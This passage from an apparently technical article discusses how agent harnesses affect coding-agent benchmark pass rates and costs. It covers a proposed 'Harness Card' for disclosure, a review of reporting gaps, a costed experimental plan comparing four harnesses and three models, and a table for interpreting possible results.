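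These results support the "mostly cost" view on the cost-share scale, but the cheapest harness also solved noticeably fewer tasks. Hermes's consistent lead is some evidence that the best harness doesn't always depend on the model, although Hermes beat OpenClaw by only 1.9 points each time. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a longer time limit, so slow work may explain some of the gaps. Code repair also may not represent terminal work in general.

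### Should every score disclose its harness?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a "Harness Card" covering seven areas:

| Area | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits |
| Tools | The list of tools, their format and how errors appear |
| Context | Maximum length, trimming, retrieval, memory and caching |
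| Scheduling | The main loop, retries, delegation and stopping rules |
| Observability | Which logs and records the harness keeps |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks and tests |
| Governance | Permissions, secrets and points that need human approval |

They also want anyone who compares models to either run them all in one specified harness or vary the harness deliberately and report how much the scores change.

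In their own experiment, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three versions of a harness, from minimal to full, with two runs on 100 code repairs. Changing the harness for a given model moved the pass rate by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5.

This result supports the paper's claim less than it seems to. The three models were chosen because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were nearly equal, which makes the model effect small from the start. The minimal harness also had no retries or trimming, and it often reached its 50-step limit before finishing a plausible fix. A higher step limit might have narrowed the gap.

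Moving from the minimal to the full version of the harness cut GPT-5.4's cost by a third and raised GLM-5.1's by 71%. For all three models, cost accounts for roughly 70% of the combined change in cost and pass rate, which suggests that, by this measure, the harness affects cost more than capability.

Baltes and Treude's review of 325 experiments with coding agents, from papers published in 2025 and 2026, also supports the case for disclosure. Only 15 experiments gave the exact version of every harness, 5 gave the dates of the runs, and 31 shared a record of every attempt. Of the 226 that compared harnesses or their settings, 35 never changed the harness without also changing something else. AI models did most of the labelling and read only the papers, so some of the missing details may be in linked code.

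Baltes and Treude also point out that the Harness Card has no place for the harness version, the date or the cost. Without these, a card would be of little use for comparing a harness's effect on cost with its effect on capability. Outsiders can't fully describe a closed product such as Claude Code on a card, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a card may not stop a team from choosing whichever harness makes its model look best.

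A single standard harness would simplify reporting. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the best that AI can do. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed harness as one valid method but object to making it universal, because any standard harness would suit some models better than others and hide improvements that come from better harnesses, and because companies have commercial reasons not to adopt it.

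Baltes and Treude suggest using a standard harness differently, as a fixed base to which researchers add one feature at a time. It would need to be open source, support both open and commercial models, and have exact releases and separately numbered extensions. Six of the eleven harnesses they checked met all these conditions, including Codex CLI, OpenHands and Pi. Baltes and Treude plan to add five features to Pi, including subagents and a planning mode, and test 16 of the 32 possible combinations. This would avoid one of the objections to a standard harness, because researchers could still measure what each feature adds.

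### A worked plan

Suppose a team wants to compare Claude Code, Codex CLI, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands on 200 new terminal tasks, using one Claude model, one GPT model and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek runs in all four harnesses. The Claude model runs in Claude Code, the GPT model runs in Codex CLI, and both also run in mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. That makes ten pairings of model and harness.

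In the main test, each pairing attempts every task three times under the standard time limit. The team then gives each pairing ten attempts at each of 50 hard tasks, with an eight-hour limit. It picks these tasks from a cheap pilot run with a model outside the comparison, so that bad luck in the main test doesn't affect the choice.

| Part | Attempts | Assumed cost per attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
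| Main test, Claude and GPT (6 pairings × 200 tasks × 3) | 3,600 | $1.00 | $3,600 |
| Main test, DeepSeek (4 × 200 × 3) | 2,400 | $0.15 | $360 |
| Long test, Claude and GPT (6 × 50 × 10) | 3,000 | $3.00 | $9,000 |
| Long test, DeepSeek (4 × 50 × 10) | 2,000 | $0.45 | $900 |
| Follow-up (5 tasks × 2 harnesses × 50) | 500 | $3.00 | $1,500 |
| Total | 11,500 | | $15,360 |

The assumed costs are rough. In Liu and Han's tests on hard code repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $0.40 per attempt, while the older Opus 5 cost $1.50 to $1.80. DeepSeek's average cost ranged from $0.03 to $0.28 across Zheng and colleagues' harnesses. The threefold increase for hard tasks is a guess, and computing time and retries would add to the cost. For comparison, the main experiment in Claw-SWE-Bench included 22,050 attempts and cost about $10,100 in total at list prices.

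Under the same assumptions about chance, the main test could detect a difference of about 5 points between two harnesses running the same model. A pairing effect would need to be about 8 points to be detected, because it combines the uncertainty of two differences. A team that expects smaller effects needs more tasks.

Follow-up runs are for tasks that a model solves in one harness but never in another. After ten failures, the chance of success on a single attempt could still be as high as 26%. Fifty more failures would lower that limit to about 5%, which is much better evidence that something in the harness prevents the model from solving the task.

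A team with little money could run DeepSeek alone, for about $1,260 before any follow-up. This would still compare cost, speed and coverage across all four harnesses, but it wouldn't show whether the results apply to other models.

### What each result would mean

An experiment like this can show several of the following patterns at once. For example, a harness might be slow with every model and also have a tool that only one model uses well.

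| Result | View it supports | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates stay within a margin chosen beforehand, but costs differ greatly | Mostly cost | GPT-5.2 on banking work: scores 2.2 points apart, costs 2.1 times apart |
| A gap closes with more time | Mostly cost, though the faster harness is still better for short deadlines | GPT-5.4 in Codex and Terminus 2 |
| A gap in single attempts nearly disappears in coverage | Better reliability, with little or no rise in the capability ceiling | The improved harness on LawBench |
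| A gap persists in coverage with a long time limit, several models and new tasks | Real capability gains | None yet on terminal tasks; the AppWorld results come closest |
| A gap reverses between models and the reversal holds up in reruns | Depends on the pairing | mini-SWE-agent against OpenCode on code repair: 9.2 points ahead with Qwen3.8-27B, 1.8 behind with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| A gain appears on the tasks used for tuning but not on new ones | None, because the harness has adapted to the benchmark | The automated search tested on 34 held-out terminal tasks |
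| A gap is no larger than the difference between reruns | None, unless the test is large enough to rule out a meaningful effect | HY4-Preview's 11-point gap, which vanished in the second run |
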